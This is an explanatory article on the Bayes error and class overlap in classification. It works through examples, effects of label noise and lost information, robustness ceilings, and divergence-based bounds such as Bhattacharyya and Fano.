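# Class overlap and the lowest achievable classification error: the Bayes error and how label overlap is measured from data

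## The lowest error any classifier can reach

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a scanned digit to a numeral from 0 to 9, or a set of blood results to "sick" or "healthy". Some inputs fit more than one class. A careless pen stroke can be a 1 or a 7, and two patients with identical blood results can have different illnesses. This is called class overlap, and where it occurs no method can be right every time. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible method. It is named after Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability used to calculate how likely each class is for a given input.

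Textbooks also call the Bayes error the Bayes risk or the Bayes probability of error. Many papers shorten "Bayes error rate" to BER, which other authors use for the balanced error rate, a different measure.

### Inputs, labels and classifiers

The input x is the information a classifier has about an example, written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a row of measurements. The label y is the class to which the example really belongs. x does not always determine y, and Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) give a simple example in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*. If the only measurement is the water content of a person's body, a low value may be caused by anything from drinking too little in hot weather to severe diarrhoea. The theory therefore treats x and y as a random pair and works with the pair's distribution, which describes how often each combination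 occurs.

There are two ways to describe such a distribution. One starts from the classes. Each class c has a prior π_c, the share of all cases that belong to it, and a class density p_c(x), a curve or surface that shows how the inputs of that class spread out (the area under the curve over a stretch of inputs is the probability of landing there). The other way starts from the input and gives the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each class given x. Bayes' theorem connects them:

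p(c | x) = π_c p_c(x) / Σ_k π_k p_k(x)

Suppose a common class has prior 0.9 and density 1 at some x, while a rare class has prior 0.1 and density 3 there. The products of prior and density are 0.9 and 0.3, so the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.25. The common class is still the better guess, even though the density at x is three times higher under the rare class.

A classifier is any function that takes an input and returns a class. Its error rate is the probability that the returned class differs from the label on a new random example. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so people split their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to build the classifier, and a test set, on which they estimate the error rate as the fraction of mistakes. This estimate can be inaccurate when the test set is small. For example, a classifier with a true error rate of 0.1 gets ten test points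 all right about one time in three.

The simplest classifier to describe is the nearest-neighbour rule, or 1-NN, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) contains the analysis that made the rule famous. Geometrically, the ball of radius r around the new point, meaning all points closer to it than r, grows until it reaches a training point, whose label the new point receives. Covering measures of overlap also use such balls, placed around training points. The rule needs no priors, densities or posteriors, only labelled points and a way to measure distance.

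### The best prediction at a single input

If the posteriors at an input x are 0.7 for class A and 0.3 for class B, a classifier that predicts A there is wrong with probability 0.3, and one that predicts B is wrong with probability 0.7. Choosing at random cannot bring the error below 0.3, because it averages these two probabilities. For example, a classifier that predicts A 70% of the time, matching the posteriors, is wrong with probability 0.42.

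In general a classifier that predicts c at x errs there with probability 1 − p(c | x), and this is smallest when c is the most probable class. The Bayes classifier is the rule that makes this choice at every input. Averaging over inputs then gives, for any classifier f,

error(f) = E[1 − p(f(X) | X)] ≥ E[1 − max_c p(c | X)] = Bayes error

where E stands for the average over random inputs X. The inequality holds because it holds at each input separately, and an average of larger numbers cannot be smaller. Devroye and colleagues prove the two-class version this way. The argument makes no assumption about f, which may be a straight line, a decision tree or a neural network of any size. It does assume that f sees x and nothing more. With another measurement added to x, the posteriors change, and so may the Bayes error.

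The formula also gives upper bounds on the Bayes error. With G classes, the largest posterior is at least 1/G, so the Bayes error is at most (G − 1)/G, as *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) notes. It also cannot exceed the error of a classifier that ignores x and always predicts the most common class. If there are two classes and 1% of cases belong to the rarer one, the Bayes error is therefore at most 0.01, however much the classes overlap. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives this as a reason to look beyond the plain error rate when class sizes are very unequal, for instance at the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the separate classes.

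For two classes, 1 minus the larger posterior is just the smaller posterior. Written with priors and densities, the Bayes error is then

∫ min(π₁p₁(x), π₂p₂(x)) dx

and this has a simple picture. Draw each class density, scaled down by its prior, on the same axes. The area that lies under both curves is the Bayes error. If no input is possible under both classes the shared area is zero, and so is the Bayes error. (The same area can also be written as a distance between the two densities, the starting point for many bounds.) With more classes the formula becomes 1 − ∫ max_i π_i p_i(x) dx, which *BOLT* (2025) describes as computationally hard for inputs with many dimensions even when all the densities are available.

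The Bayes classifier depends only on the posteriors, but the Bayes error also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Devroye and colleagues illustrate this with students who pass a course with probability x/(c + x), where x is their weekly hours of study and c is a constant. The best rule predicts a pass for anyone who studies more than c hours. At an army school where everyone must study exactly c hours, each student has an even chance of passing, so the Bayes error is 1/2. If study times are instead spread evenly between 0 and 4c, the Bayes error falls to about 0.306, although the relation between study and passing is the same.

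### Two uniform classes

In a simple example with a single number as input, class 1 is uniformly distributed from 0 to 0.6, class 2 is uniformly distributed from 0.4 to 1, and the two classes are equally common. Each class has density 1/0.6 = 5/3 on its own interval and zero outside it. Multiplying this density by the prior of 1/2 gives 5/6 on the interval.

Below 0.4 only class 1 is possible, and above 0.6 only class 2. Between 0.4 and 0.6 both are possible and the scaled densities are equal, so each posterior is 1/2. The total density in that middle stretch is 5/6 + 5/6 = 5/3, and its length is 0.2, so a third of all the data falls there. The Bayes classifier makes no errors outside the stretch and is wrong half the time inside it:

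Bayes error = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

The shared area under the two scaled curves gives the same number, 0.2 × 5/6 = 1/6. The posteriors are equal between 0.4 and 0.6, so any cut-off in that range attains this minimum. A cut-off at 0.3 has an error rate of 1/4, because it also misclassifies the class 1 points between 0.3 and 0.4, which are 1/12 of the data.

If the intervals stay the same but the priors change to 0.9 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2, a third of each class still lies in the overlap, and so does a third of all data. The posteriors there become 0.9 and 0.1, so the best rule predicts class 1 up to 0.6, and the Bayes error drops to 1/3 × 0.1 = 1/30, or about 0.033.

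### Two Gaussian classes

In the second standard example, the classes are again equally common, and the inputs of each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The mean is 0 for class 1 and Δ for class 2. The bell curve never reaches zero, so either class can produce any real number as an input.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

x²/2 − (x − Δ)²/2 = Δ(x − Δ/2)

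which is positive exactly when x is above Δ/2. The Bayes classifier therefore cuts halfway between the means and assigns each input to the nearer one. It errs on a class 1 point when that point lies more than Δ/2 above its mean, and by symmetry on class 2 points equally often. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z, this gives

Bayes error = Φ(−Δ/2)

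The error is 0.5 at Δ = 0, where the classes coincide, and falls to 0.309 at Δ = 1, 0.159 at Δ = 2 and 0.023 at Δ = 4.

If the variance is not 1, the error depends on the distance between the means in units of the standard deviation. The formula carries over to inputs with many dimensions, as long as both classes have the same covariance (the same spread and tilt of the cloud of points). *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula's exact values to check a numerical method in 784 dimensions. According to the same paper, no closed formula exists for more than two classes or for unequal covariances.

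Examples with a known Bayes error let researchers check whether a learning method reaches it. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) reports training a network on two Gaussian classes in several dimensions, with means one unit apart, and plotting its two error probabilities against the curve of best achievable trade-offs between them. The network was almost on the curve, near the point where both probabilities equal the Bayes error of 0.309. The test is easy because the best boundary is flat, but it shows that a classifier can be wrong on nearly a third of its inputs and still have almost no room to improve.

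### Overlap and Bayes error are different quantities

"The classes overlap" can mean that their ranges overlap, that a lot of data lies where both classes occur, or that the Bayes error is high. These are not equivalent. In the table below, a class's range runs from its smallest possible input to its largest. In the striped example, class 1 is spread evenly over 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, and class 2 over 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8.

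| Example | Do the ranges overlap? | Share of data at inputs both classes can produce | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, equal priors | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Two intervals, equal priors | yes | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Two intervals, priors 0.9 and 0.1 | yes | 1/3 | 0.033 |
| Gaussians, Δ = 2 | yes, everywhere | 1 | 0.159 |
| Gaussians, Δ = 4 | yes, everywhere | 1 | 0.023 |

No input in the stripes example is ambiguous, although the ranges of the two classes overlap. No single cut-off separates the classes, but a rule with three cut-offs makes no mistakes. The two intervals and the Gaussians at Δ = 2 have nearly equal Bayes errors, even though the share of the data lying where both classes occur is a third for the intervals and all of it for the Gaussians.

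The share of data in the overlap includes every input that both classes could produce, however lopsided its posteriors are. With Δ = 4, an input at 0 could come from class 2, but the odds against it are about 3,000 to 1. A stricter count includes only inputs where the less likely class has a posterior above 0.1. That leaves about 52% of the data at Δ = 2 and about 7% at Δ = 4, though these figures depend on the choice of 0.1. The Bayes error needs no such threshold, because it weights each input by the posterior of the less likely class.

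With two classes, the Bayes error is at most half the share of data in the overlap, because the smaller posterior is never above 1/2. The two-interval example with equal priors reaches this limit. The share of data in the overlap gives no useful lower bound on the Bayes error, since all the data can lie in the overlap while the Bayes error is arbitrarily close to zero.

### Excess error

A real classifier usually does worse than the Bayes classifier. The difference between its error rate and the Bayes error is its excess error, so that

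error rate = Bayes error + excess error

For two classes, lecture notes from Ohio State University derive an exact expression for the excess error. Each input where the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier contributes the gap between the two posteriors, inputs where they agree contribute zero, and the excess error is the average contribution over all inputs. Disagreements on near-ties therefore add almost nothing to the error. In the two-interval example, cut-offs at 0.4 and 0.6 give different answers on a third of the data, and both are optimal. Since the gap is never more than 1, the excess error is at most the probability of disagreeing with the Bayes classifier. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) uses this bound to study how fast nearest-neighbour methods learn.

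Excess error has several causes, which call for different remedies. *Excess Risk Decomposition* (Rosenberg, 2018) separates them in an artificial problem with known answers. Points are spread uniformly over a unit square. On one side of the diagonal, 90% of them are orange and the rest blue, and on the other side the proportions are reversed, so the Bayes error is 0.1. The classifiers are decision trees, which split the square using yes-or-no questions about one coordinate at a time, so they can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions used to classify any point.

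| Depth of tree | Error of the best possible tree | Error of a tree trained on 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| 8 | 0.102 | 0.162 |

The middle column shows approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to trees of a certain size. It falls towards 0.1 as the trees get bigger. The right-hand column adds estimation error, which comes from learning from a finite sample, and optimization error, which arises because the training procedure may not find the best tree for that sample. With 1,024 points, these added errors make the depth-8 tree worse than the depth-4 tree. With more data, the depth-8 tree improves to 0.146 at 2,048 points and to 0.121 at 8,192, an error lower than any tree of depth 4 can reach.

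A larger model reduces approximation error, more data reduces estimation error, and better training reduces optimization error, but none of these reduces the Bayes error of 0.1. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) makes the same division in its practical advice. To reduce optimization error, it recommends measures such as watching the loss curves, adjusting the learning rate (the step size in training) and averaging versions of the model saved late in training. For the Bayes error, it first recommends measuring it by collecting several labels for each example.

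More data alone does not remove every kind of excess error. In the earlier example of two intervals with priors 0.9 and 0.1, the nearest-neighbour rule stays above the Bayes error even with an unlimited training set. In the middle stretch, the closest training point is then practically at the same place as the new one, but its label is an independent draw from the same posteriors. The two labels differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the rule's overall error rate is 0.06, against a Bayes error of 0.033. A better rule removes the excess by letting the k nearest points vote, with k growing as the sample grows, but more slowly. Devroye and colleagues report that Charles Stone proved in 1977 that this rule approaches the Bayes error on every distribution, the first such proof for any rule.

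That guarantee does not include a rate of convergence. The same book shows that no learning rule has a rate that holds for all distributions, so for any sample size there are problems on which the rule is still far from the optimum. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a thousand equal stripes with alternating classes. The Bayes error is zero, but with 50 training points most stripes contain none, and the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong almost half the time. With a million points it is almost always right. Theisen and colleagues distinguish difficulty caused by a lack of samples from difficulty inherent in the distribution. The Bayes error measures only the second.

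An error rate alone does not show how much of the error comes from class overlap and how much from the classifier. A classifier that is wrong 17% of the time may be optimal, as in the two-interval example, or it may be a poor classifier for a problem with no ambiguity. Knowing the Bayes error settles the question. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* observes that when the gap between the two errors is small, further training or a larger model is unlikely to help. But the Bayes classifier is available only when the class distributions are known, which is rare in real problems, as Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) point out in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*. They warn that engineers may keep redesigning a classifier to reach an accuracy that the data do not allow. In that situation only a change to the problem itself can help, such as an additional measurement or more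 reliable labels.

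## Why classes overlap: ambiguous inputs, label errors and lost information

The change to the problem that would lower the Bayes error depends on why the classes overlap. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic et al., 2020) links these causes to familiar faults in data, treating wrong labels as a lack of accuracy and missing measurements as a lack of completeness. Some inputs stay ambiguous even in data with neither fault, and for those the Bayes error depends on what counts as a correct answer.

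### Ambiguous inputs

Suppose 5% of scanned digits could equally well be a 1 or a 7, and the rest are clear. The usual convention treats the label as a single draw from the posterior, so a classifier is right only if it names the digit the writer meant. Even the best classifier is then wrong on half of the ambiguous scans on average, so the Bayes error is 0.025.

Another convention counts any label that fits the input as correct. Both 1 and 7 are then right answers for the same ambiguous scan, and the best classifier makes no mistakes. The theory of cover complexity, a measure of how hard a dataset is, uses this convention. A bank reading the amount on a cheque needs the first convention, because the writer meant one amount. The second suits the task of naming an animal in a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog.

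The second convention also needs a rule for which labels fit an input. With two Gaussian classes, either class can produce any number, so if every possible label counted, even a classifier that ignores its input would have zero error. One remedy is to accept only labels whose posterior probability is at least a threshold t. With G classes, the largest posterior is at least 1/G, so for any t up to 1/G the Bayes classifier always chooses an accepted label.

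### Wrong labels

Suppose there are two classes, and annotators swap the label of each example with probability f, which is below 1/2 and does not depend on the input. Let m be the smaller of the two posteriors at some input. After the swaps, the less likely class appears there in two ways: it was the true label and survived, with probability m(1 − f), or the other class was the true label and an annotator swapped it, with probability (1 − m)f. The sum is

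m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f = f + (1 − 2f)m

This is still at most 1/2, so the less likely class stays less likely and the Bayes classifier makes the same predictions as before. Averaging over all inputs turns m into the original Bayes error R*:

new Bayes error = f + (1 − 2f)R*

For example, a Bayes error of 0.05 rises to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14 when f = 0.1.

Swapping 10% of the labels at random raises the Bayes error in this example from 0.05 to 0.14 when errors are counted against the swapped labels. Against the true labels, the same rule is still wrong 5% of the time. Wrong labels in the training set alone therefore leave the Bayes error on a clean test set at 0.05, but they make learning harder. Posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.82 and 0.18, so a learner needs more examples to tell which class is more likely. If the test labels are wrong too, a classifier with a measured error of 0.14 may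 already be the best possible. Lowering the Bayes error to 0.10 would require reducing the fraction of swapped labels to about 0.056, which means correcting 44% of the wrong labels.

Renggli and colleagues give a version for C classes, in which each label has probability ρ of being replaced by a class drawn uniformly from all C. The Bayes error becomes R* + ρ(1 − 1/C − R*). With two classes, half of the draws return the original label, so labels flip with probability f = ρ/2 and the formula reduces to the one above. With ten classes, ρ = 0.2 and R* = 0.05, the new Bayes error is 0.22.

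Real annotators confuse some classes more than others. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and CIFAR-N is a collection of versions with labels from human annotators. The share of wrong labels is 9% to 18% in the CIFAR-10 versions and 40% in the CIFAR-100 version. In the 9% version the rate varies from 3% to 17% between classes, and in the CIFAR-100 version from 8% to 85%. For errors of this kind, Renggli and colleagues prove that

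new Bayes error = R* + E[ρ_a p(a | X)] − E[Σ_{c≠a} t_{c→a} p(c | X)]

where a is the most probable class at X, ρ_a is the share of a's labels that change to something else, and t_{c→a} is the share of class c's labels that become a. The middle term counts labels that leave the most probable class, and the last term counts labels that join it. If R* is close to zero, the new Bayes error is simply the overall share of wrong labels, which is about 0.09 for the cleanest CIFAR-10 version.

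The theorem assumes that the most probable class at each input stays the most probable after the changes. Suppose that two classes are equally common and perfectly separable, but annotators record 60% of class 2 as class 1. Class 1 is then the most common recorded label at every input, so the best rule for the recorded labels always predicts class 1. Its error against the recorded labels is 0.2, but the formula gives 0.3. Its error against the true labels is 0.5.

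The effect of wrong labels also depends on where they fall. The increase in error at a single input is f(1 − 2m), which is zero where the classes are equally likely. In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals with equal priors, swapping 10% of labels at random raises the Bayes error from 0.167 to 0.233. If the same number of swaps all fall in the stretch where both classes occur, the Bayes error does not change. Annotators tend to make more mistakes on classes that are hard to tell apart, so a formula that assumes a constant error rate can overstate the increase.

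### Lost information

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. A second photograph from the front would show which animal it is, so the ambiguity comes from the photograph, not the animal. Compression, rounding and feature extraction can lose information in the same way.

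Applying a function T to the input x cannot lower the Bayes error. Any classifier g on T(x) makes the same predictions, and so has the same error, as the classifier g(T(x)) on x. The lowest error among classifiers on x is therefore no higher than the lowest among classifiers on T(x). So adding a measurement never raises the Bayes error, because the old input is a function of the new one. Adding random noise to the input cannot lower the Bayes error either, because the noise is independent of x and the label and does not help predict the label.

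Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020) derive the same result from the posteriors in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*. When T maps several inputs to one value, the posterior at that value is an average of the inputs' posteriors, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. T therefore raises the Bayes error when it merges inputs that have different most probable classes. The earlier striped example, with classes alternating in bands of width 0.2 from 0 to 0.8, has a Bayes error of zero. If an instrument records only whether the input is above or below 0.4, each reading covers one band of each class, and the Bayes error becomes 0.5.

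A one-to-one function keeps different inputs distinct, so applying it to the inputs leaves the Bayes error unchanged. The function |x| can raise the Bayes error from 0 to 1/2 if one class lies on the negative numbers and the other is its mirror image. A function that returns the most probable class maps all inputs to a few values without raising the Bayes error, but building it requires the Bayes classifier.

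Many systems use a network trained on one dataset to compute features for another, which can raise the Bayes error on the second. Rimanic and colleagues give the example of a function that records only whether a point in the plane lies outside a circle. It does not raise the Bayes error if one class is inside the circle and the other outside, but it does on a second dataset where the circle contains parts of both classes. They also prove that a function that does not raise the Bayes error on one distribution raises it by at most ε on another, provided the two distributions are close enough. For ε = 0.1, their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, must be below about 0.002 bits. Few pairs of real datasets are likely to be that similar.

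Features are still popular because they reduce excess error. Rimanic and colleagues advise against transforming the input before using a nearest-neighbour classifier if data is unlimited. With realistic amounts of data, however, they found that the gains from fewer dimensions and a better geometry far outweigh the loss of information.

### Identical inputs with different labels

The Bayes error is positive if and only if inputs with more than one possible label have positive total probability. Zhang and Sun's theorem requires only that some input occur with two different labels, which would make overlap easy to detect but is not quite right for a distribution. If class 1 fills the interval from 0 to 0.5 and class 2 the interval from 0.5 to 1, both including 0.5, then the input 0.5 can have either label, but the Bayes error is zero because a single point has probability zero.

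They then apply the theorem to datasets and conclude that a dataset in which no input has two labels should have a Bayes error of zero. That holds only if the dataset is the entire distribution. A sample from two Gaussian classes with means one standard deviation apart will practically never contain the same number twice, yet the Bayes error is 0.309.

Repeated inputs can be rare even when the number of possible inputs is finite. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and the label of each example is a coin toss, so the Bayes error is 0.5. A sample of 1,000 examples contains on average 0.5 pairs of identical inputs, and each pair has a 50% chance of having different labels. The sample has about a 78% chance of containing no identical inputs with different labels.

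For the same reason, counts of conflicting duplicates reveal little about label errors. In a dataset without duplicates, the count would be zero even if someone swapped a tenth of the labels. *OCCAM* (2024), a paper on cheaper image classification, reports no conflicting duplicates in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100, and 8 among 40,000 of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It concludes that these datasets have little or no label noise, but the counts are weak evidence for that.

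Conflicting labels are more common in tables of measurements. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found nearly identical inputs with different labels in five of 13 datasets. Removing these conflicts meant discarding between 3% and 32% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Most of the five had features reduced to yes-or-no values, which can make different inputs identical.

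### The separation of image datasets

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four standard datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset, next to the size of change that robustness experiments usually allow.

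| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure excludes a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training images. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images.

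These distances show that labels in the four datasets almost never contradict each other, even for near-copies. Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is always correct, even after the input moves by up to r. But this requires knowing where each class lies, which a finite training set shows only in part. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even further from the rest of its own, so the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies it.

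The measurements do not show that the Bayes error is zero. Yang and colleagues say that their results do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution unless the samples are assumed to represent it well. One reason for caution is that images with many dimensions can be far apart even when their classes overlap completely. If 50,000 "images" each consisted of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and coin tosses decided their labels, the Bayes error would be 0.5. Yet the chance that even one pair of images was within 0.9 of each other would be about 1 in 20,000. Real photographs are far more alike than random numbers, so their separation is better evidence against overlap, but a large distance alone cannot rule it out.

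The datasets also give each image only one label, which hides ambiguity. Zhang and Sun object to the separation argument for this reason, noting that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed on more than a third of the images. Yang and colleagues attribute the separation partly to curation, since such datasets leave out most dogs that look like cats. A low Bayes error on curated photographs may therefore not hold for photographs in general.

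### Requiring robustness

Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can alter a network's answer. A classifier is robust at an input if its answer is right and stays the same under every change up to a given size. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that the classifier is robust.

Requiring a classifier to stay correct when its inputs change slightly can raise the lowest achievable error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with class 1 below 0.5 and class 2 above it. A cut-off at 0.5 then makes no errors. If each input may move by up to 0.05, those between 0.45 and 0.55 can cross the cut-off and be misclassified. They make up 10% of the data, and no other rule has a lower error under this requirement.

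Zhang and Sun model the robustness requirement by spreading each input evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the class densities. This is equivalent to adding random noise, so the Bayes error cannot fall. Blurring raised it from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interleaved half-circles, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on another artificial dataset with sharper changes in density. The blurred Bayes error still underestimates the lowest achievable robust error, because a random shift causes fewer errors than the worst one. In the example with two touching intervals it is 0.025, a quarter of the true value. Their formula for the limit therefore also counts all inputs near the class boundary as errors. On Moons it gives a ceiling of 85.72% on certified robust accuracy, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel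 value, the ceiling is 67.49%, and the best result in 2023 was 62.84%.

There are good reasons to doubt the CIFAR-10 figure. First, the formula weights inputs by the blurred distribution, but test inputs come from the original one. Suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly over 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, and inputs may move by less than 0.1. A cut-off at 0.5 is then robust on every input, but the formula gives an unavoidable error of 6.25%. Second, the formula relies on image densities that Zhang and Sun estimated by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every example and adds the bumps up. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) found this kind of estimate uninformative on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10.

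Later experiments also cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a certified accuracy of 65.08%, which is below the ceiling, but one of their uncertified networks withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of the test images. That figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, since a better attack might succeed more often. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) certified 70.7% of 512 CIFAR-10 images against any change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. This covers changes of up to 2/255 in each of the 3,072 values, which have a length of at most 0.435. With only 512 images, the standard error is 2 percentage points, so the excess over 67.49% could be chance.

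### Raising the Bayes error on purpose

People who publish photographs may not want others to train models on them. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose altering the images slightly before publication so that the classes overlap more. They estimate the posterior at each image from the labels of the other images, giving more weight to those with similar features in a trained network, and compute an estimated Bayes error from these posteriors. They then adjust the pixels step by step to raise this estimate, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

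On CIFAR-10 the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A network trained on the altered images classified 28.12% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.12% after normal training. Earlier methods of this kind tend to fail when clean images are mixed in. When the new method altered half of the training set, accuracy was 69.68%, lower than the 91.16% reached by training on the clean half alone.

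The Bayes error does not explain these results. The test images were unaltered, so their Bayes error did not change and the whole loss of accuracy is excess error. Even the estimated Bayes error of the altered images is much too low to explain the loss, since the 72% error rate is about three times as high. The method's proof guarantees only that this estimate does not fall. If people could still sort the altered photographs by eye, their true Bayes error would be low. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed copies of its images, brought accuracy back up to 74.5%, so networks could also still use part of the information.

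## Bounds on the Bayes error from distances between classes

The Bayes error depends on the area that two class densities share, which shrinks as the densities differ more. The total variation distance between the densities gives the Bayes error exactly. Other measures of their difference are easier to compute but give only lower and upper bounds.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two densities is half the area between their curves:

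TV(p₁, p₂) = ½ ∫ |p₁(x) − p₂(x)| dx

The total variation distance between two class densities is the largest difference between the two classes' probabilities for the same set of inputs. It is 0 when the densities are identical and 1 when no input is possible under both.

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference: min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|. For two equally likely classes, put a = ½p₁(x) and b = ½p₂(x) and integrate. Each density has a total area of 1, so the first term gives ½, and the second gives half the total variation distance:

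R* = ½(1 − TV)

In the earlier example of two overlapping intervals with equal priors, the classes share a third of their area, so the distance is 2/3 and the Bayes error is 1/6, as before.

For unequal priors the same steps give

R* = ½ − ½ ∫ |π₁p₁(x) − π₂p₂(x)| dx

a formula that Nielsen (2014) derives in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*. With priors 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two intervals, the integral is 0.933 and the Bayes error 0.033. The distance between the unscaled densities is still 2/3, so without the priors it does not determine the Bayes error. If the two densities are identical, the integral is the difference between the priors, and the Bayes error is the smaller prior.

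### The Bhattacharyya bounds

Calculating the total variation distance is as hard as calculating the Bayes error itself. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) traces the difficulty of estimating the Bayes error to the minimum function, which has a kink wherever the classes tie. The Bhattacharyya coefficient avoids the kink by using the geometric mean of the densities instead:

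ρ = ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx

It is 1 for identical densities and 0 for densities with no inputs in common. A geometric mean is never below the smaller of its two numbers, which gives an upper bound on the Bayes error. The lower bound comes from writing |a − b| as |√a − √b| × (√a + √b) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the integral of a product. Together they are

½ − ½√(1 − 4π₁π₂ρ²) ≤ R* ≤ √(π₁π₂) ρ

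Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, say these bounds are popular because the coefficient has an exact formula for many common distributions. These include Gaussians with unequal covariances, for which the Bayes error has no closed formula. For independent measurements the coefficients multiply, so ten measurements with a coefficient of 0.9 each have a joint coefficient of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

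For the two Gaussian classes with variance 1 and means Δ apart, the geometric mean of the densities is a bell curve centred halfway between the means and scaled by exp(−Δ²/8), which is the coefficient. With equal priors, the bounds compare with the true Bayes error as follows.

| Δ | Coefficient ρ | Lower bound | Bayes error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.265 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
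| 2 | 0.607 | 0.102 | 0.159 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.068 |

At Δ = 4 the upper bound is about 15 times the lower one. The coefficient alone cannot close this gap, because problems with the same coefficient can have different Bayes errors. For example, two equally likely classes that are uniform on intervals sharing 60% of their length have a coefficient of 0.6 and a Bayes error of 0.3, which equals the upper bound. If the posteriors are instead 0.9 and 0.1 at every input, as in the earlier example of orange and blue points in a square, the coefficient is still 0.6, but the Bayes error is 0.1, which equals the lower bound.

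An upper bound on the Bayes error is uninformative if it is no lower than the error of always guessing the more common class. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and Δ = 2, the Bhattacharyya upper bound is 0.182, but always guessing the common class is wrong only 10% of the time. The true Bayes error is 0.070. Chernoff's refinement uses a weighted geometric mean, with the weight chosen to give the lowest bound. Here that puts all the weight on the rarer class and gives a bound of 0.1, the same as the error of always guessing the common class. For equally likely classes, Berisha and colleagues prove that bounds based on the Henze–Penrose divergence, which can be estimated directly from labelled points, are at least as tight as the Bhattacharyya bounds.

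### Conditional entropy and Fano's inequality

Bounds for many classes usually start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_M, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is 0 if one class is certain and log₂ M if all M classes are equally likely. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy of the posterior class probabilities, averaged over inputs.

The Bayes error depends only on the largest posterior at each input, whereas entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over four classes, the entropy rises to 1.77 bits, but the Bayes error is still 0.4.

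Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns conditional entropy into a lower bound on the error. For M classes it is

H(Y|X) ≤ h(R) + R log₂(M − 1)

where R is the error rate of any classifier and h(R) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability R. To see why it holds, imagine describing the true label to someone who already knows the classifier's guess. Saying whether the guess is right takes h(R) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability R, naming the correct class among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. The total cannot be less than the uncertainty that was there to begin with.

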